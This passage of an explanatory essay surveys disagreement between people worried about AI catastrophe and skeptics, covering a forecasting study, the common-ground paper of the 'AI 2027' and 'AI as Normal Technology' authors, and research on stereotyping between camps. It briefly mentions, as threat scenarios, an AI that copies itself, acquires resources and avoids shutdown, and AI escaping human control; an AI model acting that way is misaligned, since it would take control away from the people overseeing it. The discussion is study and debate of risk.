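| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
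| Extinction or another severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on existential catastrophe closed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. The skeptics' arguments therefore account for only part of this already small change.

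The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

The remaining difference was in the two groups' starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. A summary that portrayed the skeptics as unworried would still have been wrong, since one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

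This is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement between these two groups. It is much weaker evidence about AI ethics critics, because the skeptics were mostly professional-level forecasters and the study wasn't about bias, labor or corporate power. The organizers also chose people who seemed likely to cooperate, and moderators stepped in a few times when a discussion became combative. The study measured forecasts, not trust, so accurate summaries might still make opponents more civil even if they rarely change minds.

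### Talks between the authors of AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor have had a similar experience with the *AI 2027* team. According to AI as Normal Technology, they had eight to ten moderated conversations in about a year, though not necessarily all with that team. They prefer this format to written rebuttals because misunderstandings can surface at once. Participants can also edit the conversation before publishing it, so they feel freer to ask stupid questions.

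Debating people doesn't guarantee an accurate summary of their views. The AI Futures Project lists three debates between members of the two teams before it replied to the essay. The reply still described the AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's future as "minimally-intelligent". Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the reply to Alexander, who didn't speak in any of the three debates.

Members of both teams attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points on which the two teams agreed. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher on neither team, brought the teams together and wrote the paper's first draft.

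Much of their agreement depends on a definition. By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They also agree on these points, among others:

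- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight in 2029.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems.
- Companies should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check their systems.
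- Rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The statement in Asterisk also clears up an earlier misunderstanding. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, and AI that could do so would be far from "minimally-intelligent".

The main disagreement remained. The *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI would probably arrive within ten years, with median dates between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two teams also still disagreed about how far people can control AI without aligning it. As in the forecasters' study, they had similar expectations for the short run despite disagreeing greatly about the long run.

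Agreement between opponents also doesn't make a forecast right. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. Little more than a year after that forecast, AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, so the forecast already looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

### Meeting in person

Bracy's essay describes another kind of contact, a conference she attended in New Orleans on "Pro-Human AI". The Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, hosted it. The participants included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had died or been harmed because of AI. Bracy had never met 97% of them and wondered why she hadn't known their organizations existed. Over two days they wrote a joint declaration that combined her concerns about corporate power with others' concerns about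 families. But she says everyone there shared values about how to govern AI, so the conference doesn't show that contact would work between people whose values differ.

Contact between the camps can also go badly, even when safety researchers ask critics for their reasons, as a careful summarizer should. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* relays anecdotes about AI safety researchers who went to AI ethics conferences and asked people why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. Such direct questions may be ordinary among safety researchers, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated and became more distrustful.

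### Two camps and the stereotypes they encourage

In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that dividing people into two exclusive camps makes stereotyping easier. A writer who assumes that everyone worried about bias dismisses extinction risk can guess one of a person's views from the other, and the guess will seem safe even when that person holds both concerns. As more people sort themselves into these camps, fewer people with mixed views remain who could explain each side to the other.

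They suggest that people act as "surprising validators" by saying so when they agree with the other side, as Bracy did when she told fellow progressives that Kagan-Kans was mostly right. They also recommend testing disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Finally, they suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different teams, so that nobody has to choose one for the whole organization.

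Bristow and colleagues take the argument about sorting from research on political conflict and cite climate change and COVID-19 as warnings. They haven't measured whether sorting leads people in AI to misstate each other's views. The coauthorship figures suggest that sorting is far from complete, since half of the regular authors had used terms from both fields. The forecasters' study suggests that the camps would still disagree without the stereotypes. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* itself says that the main difference between the camps is arguably how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control.

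Because the 2023 paper has to describe the two stereotypes to criticize them, it also takes the unusual precaution of telling readers who are short of time to skip the description and go straight to the part that debunks it.
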